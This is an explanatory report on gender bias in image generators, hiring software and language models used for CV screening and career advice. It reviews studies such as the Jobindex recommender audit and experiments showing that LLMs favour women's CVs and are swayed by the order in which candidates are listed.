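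In other exceptions, the pictures show a smaller gender imbalance than the real one, or reverse it. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), five of six generators drew surgeons as 92% to 100% men, but the sixth, FLUX, drew more women than men and made 83% of hospital directors women. *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists* found that women, who are 27% of American eye doctors, were 31% of those in generated pictures and 36% of those in pictures from search engines. A reversal can also turn a majority of women into a minority. Women are 53% of England's specialty doctors, according to health service data in *Seeing Is Believing?*, but were only 14% of those drawn by one generator and 21% of those drawn by another.

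Results for DALL-E 3 vary too much to describe it as favouring women in general. *The Digital Mirror* (2025), which used Finnish employment statistics, found only one woman among DALL-E 3's pictures of male-dominated occupations, while the generator Ideogram matched the real shares in every group of occupations. *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images* (Böckling, Marquenie and Siegert, 2025) found that both DALL-E 3 and FLUX.1 drew too many men in STEM occupations. The excess was smaller when a German prompt included both the male and female forms of the job title.

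Automatic rewriting of prompts may explain some of the disagreement. DALL-E 3 uses a language model to expand the user's prompt before generating an image, so "a scientist" can become "a woman scientist in a laboratory". *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025) tested this kind of rewriting with several language models and found that it made the pictures more varied. In the engineer example, rewriting makes the request match captions that mention sex instead of captions that don't. A company can change its rewriting instructions without retraining the generator, so two audits of the same product a few months apart could reach opposite conclusions.

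Rewriting prompts also lets the company choose women's share of the pictures. An instruction to draw women half the time would greatly overstate their share of engineers and understate their share of occupations in which most workers are women.

### Generated faces and real candidates

The newest generators also affect how people judge real job applicants. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) audited 27 generators, including OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2. It measured how attractive the faces were but not how many were women's. For all 23 generators with enough rated pictures, people rated the generated faces as more attractive than photographs of real people.

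In a preregistered experiment, 570 American adults assessed applicants for a customer service job. Those who had first seen applicants with especially attractive AI-generated faces gave lower hiring ratings to a later set of real people and put fewer of them forward for interview. Retouched photographs had no such effect. The effect could harm women more than men if image generators idealise women more, but the three automated measures of attractiveness gave conflicting results on which sex's generated faces scored higher.

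## Candidate recommendations at a Danish job portal

The best-known case of hiring software that learned to favour men is a tool that Amazon built and then abandoned. Dastin (2018) described it for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, drawing on five unnamed people who knew the project. In 2014 a team in Edinburgh started building programs to rate job applicants from one to five stars. They made 500 models for different jobs and locations, and trained them on CVs sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the system did not rate women and men alike for technical jobs. It marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed".

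Dastin's report gives no figure for the size of the effect or for women's share of the top-rated candidates, so it can't show whether the tool amplified the gap in Amazon's applications. It also doesn't make clear whether the models learned to look for people who resembled past applicants or past hires. Amazon removed the effect of the particular words it had found but couldn't be sure that the models wouldn't pick up others. The tool also often recommended unqualified people, and Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

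Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates". Axios' *Amazon's AI recruiter favored men* (2018) treats this as a denial of the Reuters account, in which recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but did not rely entirely on them. According to Dastin, Amazon did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations. Nobody has shown that any woman was denied a job because of the tool.

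### How Jobindex finds candidates

There is much better evidence about a tool that recruiters use every day. Jobindex is Denmark's largest job portal, and employers pay it to find candidates. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact about 23 people per vacancy to encourage them to apply. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies that these recruiters handled over 27 months, from April 2023 to July 2025. (Kaya works for Jobindex.)

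Since 2023, a recommender system has shown recruiters a list of 100 CVs for each vacancy before they start their own search. Recruiters skipped the list for 21,695 vacancies and used it for the other 37,070, usually adding more candidates from their own searches afterwards.

Kaya and Bogers described the model behind the list in an earlier paper, *An exploration of sentence pair classification* (2023). They started with BERT, an older language model that had been trained to predict whether one sentence is likely to follow another. They replaced the two sentences with a job advertisement and a CV, and trained the model further on past matches and mismatches. The model scores the two texts together, and the 100 CVs with the highest scores go on the list.

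The training data included candidates' replies to recruiters who had contacted them about a job, so the model may have learned from recruiters' past choices about whom to contact as well as from candidates' interest. Kaya and Bogers suggest that it picked up bias from the years when recruiters could still see names and photographs. Jobindex removed both from its search results in September 2021 and stopped asking new job seekers for their gender. It didn't retrain the model during the 27-month study, so the model's recommendations could not affect its own training during that time.

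Because Jobindex no longer records gender, Kaya and Bogers had to infer it for many people from their first names. In tests, the method was about 99% accurate when it assigned a gender, but gender was still unknown for almost 23% of the CVs in the database. The trends were the same when they analysed only people who had stated their gender.

### What the model and the recruiters chose

Kaya and Bogers calculated selection-rate ratios, where 1 means that women and men with CVs online had equal chances of being picked. To compare the model with the recruiters, they took the same number of candidates from the top of the model's list as the recruiter had contacted for that vacancy.

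| Who chose | Vacancies | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Model (top candidates) | All 58,765 | 0.699 |
| Model (top candidates) | 37,070 where the recruiter used the list | 0.710 |
| Recruiters alone | 21,695 where the recruiter skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who looked at the list first | 37,070 where the recruiter used the list | 0.854 |

Women were about 48% of the people in the database whose gender was known, so a ratio of 0.699 means that about 39% of the model's top candidates were women. The share was about 43% for recruiters alone and 44% for recruiters who looked at the list first. Among 23 selected candidates, about nine would be women if the model chose and about ten if the recruiters did.

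American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The model's ratio is below 0.8 and the recruiters' ratio is just above it. However, the rule has no legal force in Denmark, and Kaya and Bogers use it only as an illustration.

The recruiters' choices became more balanced as they looked more closely. When they worked without the list, the ratio was 0.687 for the CVs that appeared on their screens, 0.693 for the CVs they clicked on and 0.813 for the candidates they contacted. Contacting more women did not appear to reduce positive replies, as vacancies with higher ratios received very slightly more of them (a correlation of only 0.067).

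Differences between recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in the ratio from one vacancy to another. This suggests that the imbalance didn't come from a few prejudiced recruiters. It doesn't rule out a bias that most recruiters share, or one that comes from the search engine they all use.

### Results by type of job

Kaya and Bogers also calculated the ratio for each of Jobindex's 87 job categories, using only the CVs in that category. These figures describe the people recruiters contacted, not the model's recommendations. The last column is calculated from the published averages.

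| Category | Women among CVs | Selection-rate ratio | Women among those contacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics and auto | 17.9% | 0.62 | about 12% |
| Electrician | 18.7% | 0.59 | about 12% |
| Construction and civil engineering | 21.5% | 0.58 | about 14% |
| Telecommunications and data communication | 23.8% | 0.37 | about 10% |
| Executive management and boards | 24.7% | 1.39 | about 31% |
| Childcare | 63.7% | 0.73 | about 56% |
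| Nurse and midwife | 70.5% | 0.87 | about 68% |
| Medical secretary | 88.3% | 2.43 | about 95% |

Recruiters amplified the gender gap in the technical categories, where women were already scarce. They narrowed it in executive management by contacting women at a higher rate than men, and in childcare and nursing by contacting men at a higher rate. Among medical secretaries, they amplified women's majority. They contacted women at a higher rate than men in only 13 of the 87 categories.

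Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may know which jobs have a gender imbalance and try to compensate for it. That would fit the results for childcare and management, but not those for electricians or telecommunications. Experiments with matched applications have also found that employers favour men in male-dominated jobs, but those employers could see the applicants' names.

The job categories contribute to the uncertainty. Software assigns each CV to one or more categories, and Jobindex built that software partly from records of which jobs people had interacted with. The "electrician" category could therefore include an office administrator who once applied to an electrical firm. If a larger share of the women than of the men in the category are administrators, recruiters looking for electricians will contact the women at a lower rate, even if they treat all qualified electricians alike.

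The published figures cover only the ten most male and the ten most female categories. None of these is software development, so the study's closest evidence on computing is the telecommunications category.

### Does the model amplify the gap?

Women are 48% of the people in the database but only about 39% of the model's top candidates. The ratio of 0.699 may therefore mean that the model amplifies the gender gap, but it also depends on which vacancies employers post, because the comparison includes everyone with a CV online, whatever job they could do.

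Suppose a portal has two sectors, IT and care, with 1,000 CVs in each. Employers want 100 candidates for IT jobs and 50 for care jobs, and the software picks women and men in each sector in proportion to their numbers.

| Sector | Women with CVs | Men with CVs | Women picked | Men picked | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT | 200 | 800 | 20 | 80 | 1.0 |
| Care | 800 | 200 | 40 | 10 | 1.0 |
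| Both | 1,000 | 1,000 | 60 | 90 | 0.67 |

The overall ratio was 0.67, slightly lower than the Jobindex model's, although the software treated women and men equally in both sectors. Women did worse overall only because employers wanted more IT candidates than care candidates. If employers had wanted 50 IT candidates and 100 care candidates, the same software would have produced a ratio of 1.5.

Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, and it has misled people before. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) reports that the six largest graduate departments at the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 45% of the men who applied and 30% of the women, also a ratio of 0.67. Yet four of the six departments admitted women at a higher rate than men, and in the other two women were only 3 or 4 percentage points behind. The overall gap arose because about half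 of the men had applied to the two departments that were easiest to get into, compared with 7% of the women.

Many of the people involved in hiring at Jobindex would also reject the whole database as a baseline. For *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, Kaya and Bogers (2025) interviewed 26 Jobindex employees, nine job seekers and five employers about what would make a list of candidates fair. Almost all said that candidates should be qualified, and several wanted the list to match the mix of women and men among qualified people. One said that if five of 25 qualified candidates are women, one in five of the people contacted should be a woman.

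The main ratios from 2026 don't meet this standard, because Jobindex has no record of who was qualified for each vacancy. (Kaya and Bogers also warn that judging people by their qualifications can be unfair in itself, if women have had fewer chances to gain the experience that employers ask for.)

Comparing the model with recruiters on the same vacancies avoids much of the problem. On the 37,070 vacancies where recruiters used the list, the model's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710 and the people the recruiters contacted had a ratio of 0.854, so the model's selection leaned further towards men. The mix of vacancies can't explain the difference, because both groups contain the same number of people for each vacancy.

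This still doesn't establish that the model amplified the gap. If picking fairly from the qualified candidates for these vacancies would give a ratio of 0.85, then the recruiters reflected the qualified pool and the model amplified the gap. But if it would give 0.71, the model reflected the pool and the recruiters favoured women.

The results by category count against the second possibility. If recruiters had generally favoured women over equally qualified men, they should have contacted women at a higher rate in most categories, but they did so in only 13 of 87. This evidence is not conclusive, because the categories are crude and a few large ones could outweigh many small ones. Still, the model probably amplified the gap among qualified candidates, though nobody has measured by how much.

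Kaya and Bogers don't report the ratio at which recruiters chose women before 2021, so we can't tell whether the model exaggerated its training data, as Stable Diffusion seemed to do with programmers. If that ratio was 0.7, the model may simply have learned to copy the recruiters.

### Does looking at the list help?

Recruiters who first looked at the model's list contacted a more balanced group than recruiters who skipped it, even though the list itself was less balanced than either group. Kaya and Bogers conclude that the combination of human and software is "more than the sum of its parts", but this is the least secure of their findings.

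Nobody assigned the recruiters at random to use the list or skip it. They decided for each vacancy, often according to how difficult it looked and which industry it was in, so the two groups of vacancies may have differed from the start. The model's own recommendations suggest that they did. The ratio for its full list of 100 was 0.642 across all vacancies and 0.659 where recruiters used the list, which implies about 0.61 where they skipped it. The same model, working without any help, therefore chose more women for the first group of vacancies than for the second. That difference of about 0.05 is as large as the difference between 0.854 and 0.813 that Kaya and Bogers attribute to combining human and software. (Their text gives the latter difference as 0.063, but their table gives 0.041.)

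Kaya and Bogers also separate the people recruiters contacted from the model's list, for whom the ratio was 0.791, from those recruiters found afterwards in their own searches, for whom it was 0.876. Seeing the list may have changed how recruiters searched, as Kaya and Bogers suggest. But recruiters may also have relied more on their own searches when filling jobs for which more women were available. Or they may have already contacted the most obvious men from the list, which left more women among the suitable people still to find.

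Deliberate correction seems unlikely, because the search results don't show a candidate's gender. In the earlier interviews, Kaya and Bogers described a search for a well-paid IT manager in which all the top results were men. Some interviewees thought this was a problem, while others assumed that the men were better qualified or that the search terms had caused it. None of the recruiters considered whether they would notice such a skew in their own work.

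Over the 27 months, the ratio rose both for recruiters who used the list and for the model's top candidates. The model never changed, so changes in the CVs or the vacancies must have raised its ratio. The same changes could have raised the recruiters' ratio, though the recruiters might also have been learning to make up for the list's weaknesses.

Jobindex doesn't find out whom employers hire, so none of these ratios shows how many women got jobs. In *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025) show that requiring equal numbers of women and men on a shortlist doesn't necessarily increase the diversity of the people hired, even if the hiring manager has no gender bias. The increase is smaller when the manager and the software look for the same things. For example, if software ranks engineers by years of experience and an employer adds less experienced women to balance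 the shortlist, a manager who also chooses by experience will reject most of them, but one who cares more about a practical test might hire many of them.

### Barcelona's public employment agency

An audit of Barcelona Activa, the city council's employment agency, examined more stages of recruitment and had the opposite problem. Its overall figure looked fair, but its more detailed figures did not. The agency's analysts turn an employer's requirements into keywords and filters, search for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue, and choose a shortlist from the results. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy.

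Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which is not a significant difference. The shortlists were less even.

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
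| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women were as likely as men to be shortlisted for the worst-paid jobs and for part-time jobs, but less likely to be shortlisted for better-paid and full-time jobs. Galdón-Clavell argues that an auditor who checked only the overall results would have judged the agency fair.

That argument is right about hiring, but it partly compares different stages. The overall parity is among people hired, while the gaps are among people shortlisted. A simple count of everyone shortlisted would also have shown women behind. The hiring figures are also weak evidence of parity, because the agency doesn't systematically record what employers do with its shortlists.

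The results by sector matter more for STEM. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but only 14.6% of those shortlisted, which implies that matched women were shortlisted at about 0.46 times the rate of matched men. Women's share also fell by 6.8 percentage points in industry and metallurgy and by 4.4 points in energy. In healthcare, where women were 70.7% of matched candidates, their share rose by 4.9 points. Shortlisting amplified the existing imbalance in all four sectors.

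In fifteen of the twenty sectors, however, including technology and engineering, women's share didn't change significantly between matching and shortlisting. Women in those two sectors were matched to vacancies with lower minimum salaries than men's on average, which an audit that only counted women on shortlists would have missed. The difference was €2,012 in internet and technology and €1,994 in engineering and automotive.

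The records don't include candidates' skills or work history, so differences in experience might explain these gaps. Galdón-Clavell argues that women's preferences can't explain the gap in full-time jobs, since analysts rather than candidates do the matching. But the analysts search profiles that candidates wrote, and a woman who wants part-time work may have said so in hers.

The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period, the share of all candidates shortlisted fell from about 18% to 9%. Halving both sexes' rates would alone have reduced the gap to about 3.3 points, so women's relative position also improved. Assuming equal numbers of women and men, the ratio of women's shortlisting rate to men's rose from about 0.69 to 0.87.

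Nobody can tell whether the candidates, the platform or the analysts caused this improvement. TalentClue keeps its ranking method secret, even from the agency that uses it. It also lets analysts filter candidates by sex, and Barcelona Activa kept no record of when they did.

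## Language models choosing between men's and women's CVs

Recruiters can now give two CVs to a large language model, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and ask which candidate is better. In most tests of such comparisons, language models favour women, whereas the Jobindex recommender favoured men.

*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) tested 22 models on 70 professions. Language models first wrote ten CVs and ten job descriptions for each profession, without names or other signs of gender. For each job description, Rozado took two CVs from that profession, put a man's name on one and a woman's on the other, and asked every model who was better qualified. He then swapped the names and asked again in a fresh conversation. A model that ignored the names would choose women half the time.

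In Rozado's experiment, the models chose women's CVs in 56.9% of 30,690 usable answers. All 22 models significantly favoured women, and the preference was no smaller in larger models or in those that reason at length before answering.

| What the models saw | Result |
|---|---|
| Names only | Women chosen 56.9% of the time |
| Names and a line stating each candidate's gender | Women chosen 58.9% |
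| "Candidate A" for the man, "Candidate B" for the woman | Candidate A chosen 52.3% |
| The same labels, each given equally often to men and women | Women and men chosen equally |
| Pronouns, such as "she/her", after one of the two names | Candidate with pronouns chosen 53.0% |

The apparent preference for men in the third row is a preference for the letter A. It disappeared once Rozado split the labels evenly between men and women. Equal results were then expected, because nothing in the text revealed anyone's sex. Replacing the names with neutral labels therefore confirmed that the names had caused the original preference.

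The models chose women's CVs more often than men's in all 70 professions, and the difference was small enough to be chance only for carpenters. The professions included software engineering, so the preference extends to at least one mathematics-heavy field. It tended to be stronger in professions with a higher share of women (a correlation of 0.48). The models' choices seem to reflect both a general preference for women and a stereotype about which jobs women do.

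### The first CV usually wins

The order of the CVs affected the models' choices more than the names did. The models chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time, and only one of the 22 favoured the second. Since women were listed first in half the comparisons, these averages imply that the models chose the woman about 70% of the time when she was listed first and 43% when she was listed second. If an earlier program had listed the men first, the same models would mostly have chosen men.

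The order of the candidates also explains much of the best-known evidence for a preference for men. In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) showed six small, freely available models 332,044 job advertisements from an Indian government portal and asked them to choose between two equally qualified candidates, "Mr. X" and "Ms. X", for each one. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

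| Model | Women chosen, original order | Women chosen, order reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral | 1.4% | 99.9% | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 17.3% | 19.6% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 | 41.0% | 41.1% | 41% |
| Granite 3.1 | 61.3% | 79.6% | 70% |
| Llama 3 | 73.2% | 99.5% | 86% |
| Gemma 2 | 87.3% | 99.2% | 93% |

Two of the six models favour men and three favour women when the results are averaged over both orders of the CVs, although Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi conclude that most of the models favour men. The apparent bias of the sixth model, Ministral, comes almost entirely from the order.

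The results for Llama 3.1 are more reliable, because order made no difference to its choices. It chose women for 31% of construction jobs and 50% of jobs in personal care. It was also less likely to choose a woman when an advertisement asked for skills in web development, application development or computer hardware. These and other male-linked skills each lowered the likelihood by 1.6 to 4.5 percentage points. The model saw no CVs, so its choices depended mostly on what it associated with each job, which makes the experiment a good test of stereotypes but unlike real recruitment.

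### Why other studies disagree

The preference can almost disappear when models score CVs instead of choosing between them. When the models Rozado tested rated each CV separately from 1 to 10, women averaged 8.65 and men 8.61, according to Rozado's blog. A very slight preference may be enough to decide the result if a model must choose between two nearly equal candidates.

Models do sometimes show a gender preference in the scores they give, however. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had five models score 60 Japanese-language CVs under men's and women's names. The CVs scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale under women's names, although Japanese management is heavily male. The difference was clear in four of the five models.

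Opposite effects in different occupations can also cancel out in an average. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) tested a language model on more than 14,000 artificial CVs designed to resemble those of Mexican workers. Presenting a woman as a man raised her score for jobs such as truck driver, while presenting a man as a woman raised his score for nursing and primary teaching. Some effects like these could be hidden in Rozado's single-CV scores across 70 professions.

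The age of the model is another possible explanation. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 13 models on whether to call back individual candidates for real entry-level jobs in the United States. GPT-3.5, from 2023, recommended calling back men 1.9 percentage points more often than women. Of the twelve newer models, ten favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points, and two had no significant preference. One of those two was GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026.

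This apparent change of direction between model generations depends on a single old model, and other researchers found that older models favoured women too. *JobFair*, an earlier benchmark by Wang, Wu and colleagues, reported bias against men in how models scored CVs. According to Hoffstedde and colleagues, GPT-3.5 showed that bias in every industry tested. The same model can therefore favour either sex, depending on the task.

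Details of the prompt also matter. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) used real CVs from information technology, making it the most direct test of a STEM field. With a simple prompt that warned against discrimination, the models treated women and men almost equally. When the researchers added a company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the models favoured women. In one of these settings, Claude 4 Sonnet's interview recommendation rate was 10 to 11 percentage points higher for women than for men. Removing phrases about diversity from the company's description made little difference.

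A model that favours women in hiring may still recommend lower pay for them. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked seven older models three separate questions about each CV. On average, the models rated women as more qualified and were 14% more likely to hire them, but five of the seven recommended lower pay for women. Averaged across industries, the pay gap was less than 3 cents on the dollar.

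### Where the preference comes from

Differences in how women and men write can't have caused these results, because the text was identical apart from the signs of gender. Such differences in writing could still affect real applications, as when Amazon's abandoned tool favoured verbs more common on men's CVs.

The two remaining possible causes are the text a model learns from and the training that follows. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then train it further on example answers and feedback to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Many researchers suspect that this later training overcorrects for sexism in the original text.

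Two papers tested this by comparing models before and after the later training. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) covered 177 American occupations and stated each candidate's gender outright. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) covered 76 graduate occupations, including many kinds of engineer, and signalled gender through the candidate's name. The table converts both papers' results into the increase in a candidate's odds of being chosen if she is a woman. The conversion is rough for *Monocultural Biases*, which reports percentage points.

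| | Base models | After later training |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | about 3% | about 13% |
| Bone and colleagues | about 8% | about 13% |

The papers agree closely on the finished models but not on what caused the preference. Wang and colleagues found that later training produced most of it, while Bone and colleagues found that most of it existed before that training. More than half of the small increase that Bone and colleagues found after later training came from one model, Nemotron Nano 3.

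Even in Wang and colleagues' fivefold increase, much of the change may come from the models choosing less randomly overall, rather than learning to favour women in particular. Their base models chose almost at random, and even qualifications had little effect. Later training multiplied the weight on every qualification by between 3.4 and 4.5, and the weight on being a woman by 5.0. The advantage of being a woman therefore grew by only about 10% to 50% relative to a qualification such as education.

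Wang and colleagues also examined the data used in the later training of the Olmo 3 models. Among the examples meant to teach safe behaviour, 5.8% mentioned gender, and some of those argued for equal treatment. But when Bone and colleagues tested Olmo after each stage of its later training, its preference for women stayed almost the same, at 2.6 points in the base model, 2.6 after training on example answers and 2.4 at the end. Neither team retrained a model without the material on equality, so researchers have not directly tested the popular explanation that fairness training causes the preference.

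There is better evidence about how the preference operates inside a finished model. As a model reads, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. Karvonen and Marks averaged these lists separately for texts about men and about women, and used the difference to find a direction, *u*, that tracks gender. While the model read a CV, they replaced each list *v* with

*v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) *u*,

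where *b* is the midpoint between the male and female averages along *u*. This gives every candidate the same neutral value on that measure and leaves the rest of the list alone. They made the same correction for race. The remaining gaps were usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5, so the models' internal record of gender does affect their choices. It doesn't reveal which stage of training made that record matter.

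Telling a model to ignore gender works less well. Hoffstedde and colleagues tried this in Japanese, and the gap shrank only from 0.16 to 0.14 points, which could be chance. Reading the model's explanations doesn't help much to detect bias. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 CVs for which changing the candidate's apparent race or gender changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, and the model's stated reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

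### What the preference would do to a shortlist

These models favoured women even though they learned from text written in a world where most engineers are men. Wang and colleagues found that the models favoured women by 13%, compared with about 4% for human employers in a review of experiments. By contrast, image generators that learned from similarly unequal material drew almost no female programmers. Unequal training data is therefore not enough to predict whether a system will reflect or amplify the inequality.

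Rozado's models chose women 1.32 times as often as men. If that ratio held for an engineering job with 25% women among equally strong applicants, women would make up about 31% of the people selected. The software would weaken the gap without coming close to reversing it. For a nursing job with 80% women among the applicants, the same ratio would produce a selection that was 84% women, which amplifies the gap. (The true effect would probably be smaller in engineering and larger in nursing, given the correlation with women's share of each profession.)

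In both cases, a man could lose a job he would have been offered with a woman's name on his CV. Wang and colleagues estimate that being a woman helped a candidate about as much as an extra year of education. The advantage was slightly larger in better-paid occupations and smaller for candidates with no work experience, so it may help women less when they apply for their first job.

### Artificial CVs and real employers

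Rozado used CVs that language models had written to be similar in quality. Real applicants differ more, so fewer choices between them are close enough for a name to decide. Artificial CVs can't fully explain the preference, since Karvonen and Marks found it with real CVs, and Wang and colleagues found it between candidates with different qualifications. Rozado's models also had to pick one candidate, whereas an employer can interview both or neither.

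A preference shared by many models could matter more than the same preference in one company, because a candidate rejected by one employer's model may also be rejected by the next employer's. Bone and colleagues found that at least nine of their ten base models gave 5.6% of candidates less than an even chance against a rival. After later training, the share was 17.3%. Age accounted for most of the differences between groups, with candidates over 40 doing worst.

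It is unclear how often employers let a language model make such choices. Bone and colleagues cite a British survey in which 62% of companies used AI in hiring, and Gerszberg and colleagues cite an American estimate of about one in four organisations, but both figures could include tasks such as writing job advertisements. None of these experiments checked whether recruiters accepted the model's recommendations. The recruiters at Jobindex contacted a more balanced group than their software recommended, and recruiters might also overrule a language model that favours women.

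These results don't show that commercial hiring software is free of bias against women. In June 2026, according to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software to large employers, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against women, Black applicants and older workers. The claims are unproven, but these results don't refute them, because Workday's customers don't necessarily use the models or prompts that researchers have tested, and their applicants' CVs differ in much more than a name.

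## Language models advising on degrees and careers

Language models that choose between CVs mostly favour women, but models that give study and career advice mostly steer women away from STEM. Advice also comes earlier, because recruiting software can choose only among people who already have a CV, while a chatbot can influence a seventeen-year-old who hasn't ruled anything out yet. *Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which the share of students using AI rose from 66% to 92% between 2024 and 2025, though much of that use was probably for coursework.

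In an early test, reported in *Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Due, Das and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT-3.5 a child's name and an age between 10 and 16, and asked for ten things the child could become. The model made fewer STEM suggestions for girls' names than for boys' in English, Danish, Catalan and Hindi. In a pilot with two names, "Anna" received an average of 2.4 STEM suggestions out of ten, and "John" received 3.6. That model is now obsolete, but later studies have found similar differences with much subtler cues.

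### Changing the word endings in Italian

Students asking for advice in Italian can hardly avoid revealing their sex. An undecided student is a *studente indeciso* if male and a *studentessa indecisa* if female. In *Beyond Names*, Benedetto, Donvito and colleagues (2026) tested whether these endings alone change which degrees a model recommends.

The researchers asked eleven models to suggest five university courses. Five models came from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and three from Google, and the newest dated from 2025. The prompts referred to the student in masculine, feminine or neutral forms (with a symbol in place of the gendered ending) and did not mention interests or marks. Another set of prompts gave no information about the student.

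In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended computer engineering, then economics and management, to both a man and a woman. Its other three recommendations were medicine, communication science and biotechnology for the man, and nursing, linguistic mediation and psychology for the woman.

Benedetto and colleagues scored each list from 0 to 15, giving a STEM course five points in first place, four in second, and so on down to one in fifth. They followed the Italian education ministry's definition of STEM, which includes biology and architecture but not medicine. If biotechnology counts as biology, the man's list above scores 6 and the woman's 5. The score therefore doesn't capture the most striking difference between the lists, which is that the man was told to consider medicine and the woman nursing.

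The researchers compared groups of lists using the earth mover's distance, which is the average number of points by which the scores in one group would have to shift to match those in the other. Across all models and prompts, the distance between masculine and feminine forms was 1.20 points, compared with 0.33 between masculine and neutral forms. About 7% of the lists for feminine prompts scored 0 or 1, while the lowest scores for the other groups were typically around 4.

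The group averages can't differ by more than this distance, so they differed by at most 1.2 points out of 15, roughly the effect of moving one STEM course down one place in the list.

Adding a typical man's or woman's name increased the difference in STEM scores from 1.20 to 1.73, so the endings alone produced 69% of the larger difference. The paper's headline figure, "up to 76%", comes from a different measure, based on the whole mix of subjects.

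When a prompt gave no information about the student, the models recommended nearly the same mix of subjects as they did to men. They showed men a narrower range of courses than women, so men may also lose out. Smaller models usually had larger gaps, but newer models weren't reliably better. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the smallest gap in STEM scores, while Claude 4 Sonnet did no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

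### Advising a student and playing one

Much of the Italian result comes from prompts that no student would write. Benedetto and colleagues phrased their question in three ways, and the gap was about five times as large for one phrasing as for the other two.

| Prompt | What it asks | Distance between masculine and feminine |
|---|---|---|
| "I am a student" | Which courses should I consider? | 0.50 |
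| "My son" or "my daughter" | Which courses should he or she consider? | 0.57 |
| "You are a student" | Which courses are you considering? | 2.62 |

The overall figure of 1.20 is close to the average of these three. In the third prompt, the model plays an undecided student, so it predicts what such a student would be considering. For someone who wants advice, the gap was about half a point out of 15. Chance alone produces small positive distances, because a distance can't be negative. With the "I am a student" prompts, the masculine and neutral forms were 0.20 apart. The gap in real advice is probably genuine but small.

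Benedetto and colleagues think that training against bias has worked for ordinary questions but left the underlying associations in the models, where role-play brings them out. That is plausible, but the models may instead be imitating real students. Fewer women than men study engineering, so an accurate imitation of a female student would mention it less often. Either way, companies that use language models to simulate students or customers should expect much more stereotyping than a student asking for advice would see.

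### How picking the likeliest answer can exaggerate a difference

A language model calculates a probability for each possible continuation of a text, and a separate step picks one. If that step always picks the most likely one, a small difference in probability can completely change the advice.

| Probability the model gives to | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Teaching | 0.26 | 0.26 |
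| Likeliest answer | Engineering | Teaching |

Suppose a model's career estimates for men and women differ only for engineering, which has a probability of 0.30 for men and 0.25 for women. Teaching falls between those two figures, and no other career is above 0.25. If the model names only the most probable career, it will recommend engineering to every man and teaching to every woman. If the probabilities matched what equal numbers of men and women really want, women would be 45% of those who want to be engineers (25 of every 55) but none of those advised to become one.

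Developers can reduce this effect with a setting called temperature. At temperature *T*, the chance of picking an answer with probability *p* is proportional to *p*<sup>1/*T*</sup>. At *T* = 1, the model picks each answer with probability *p*, and as *T* approaches 0, its chance of picking the most likely answer approaches 1. The next table applies this formula to the example and shows how often the model picks engineering when choosing between engineering and teaching.

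| Temperature | Men | Women | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 49% | 5 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 48% | 9 |
| 0.1 | 81% | 40% | 40 |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 |

Picking the most likely answer can also remove a difference. If engineering had a probability of 0.40 for men and 0.30 for women, with teaching still at 0.26, the model would recommend engineering to everyone. This method exaggerates a gap only when the most likely answer differs between the sexes.

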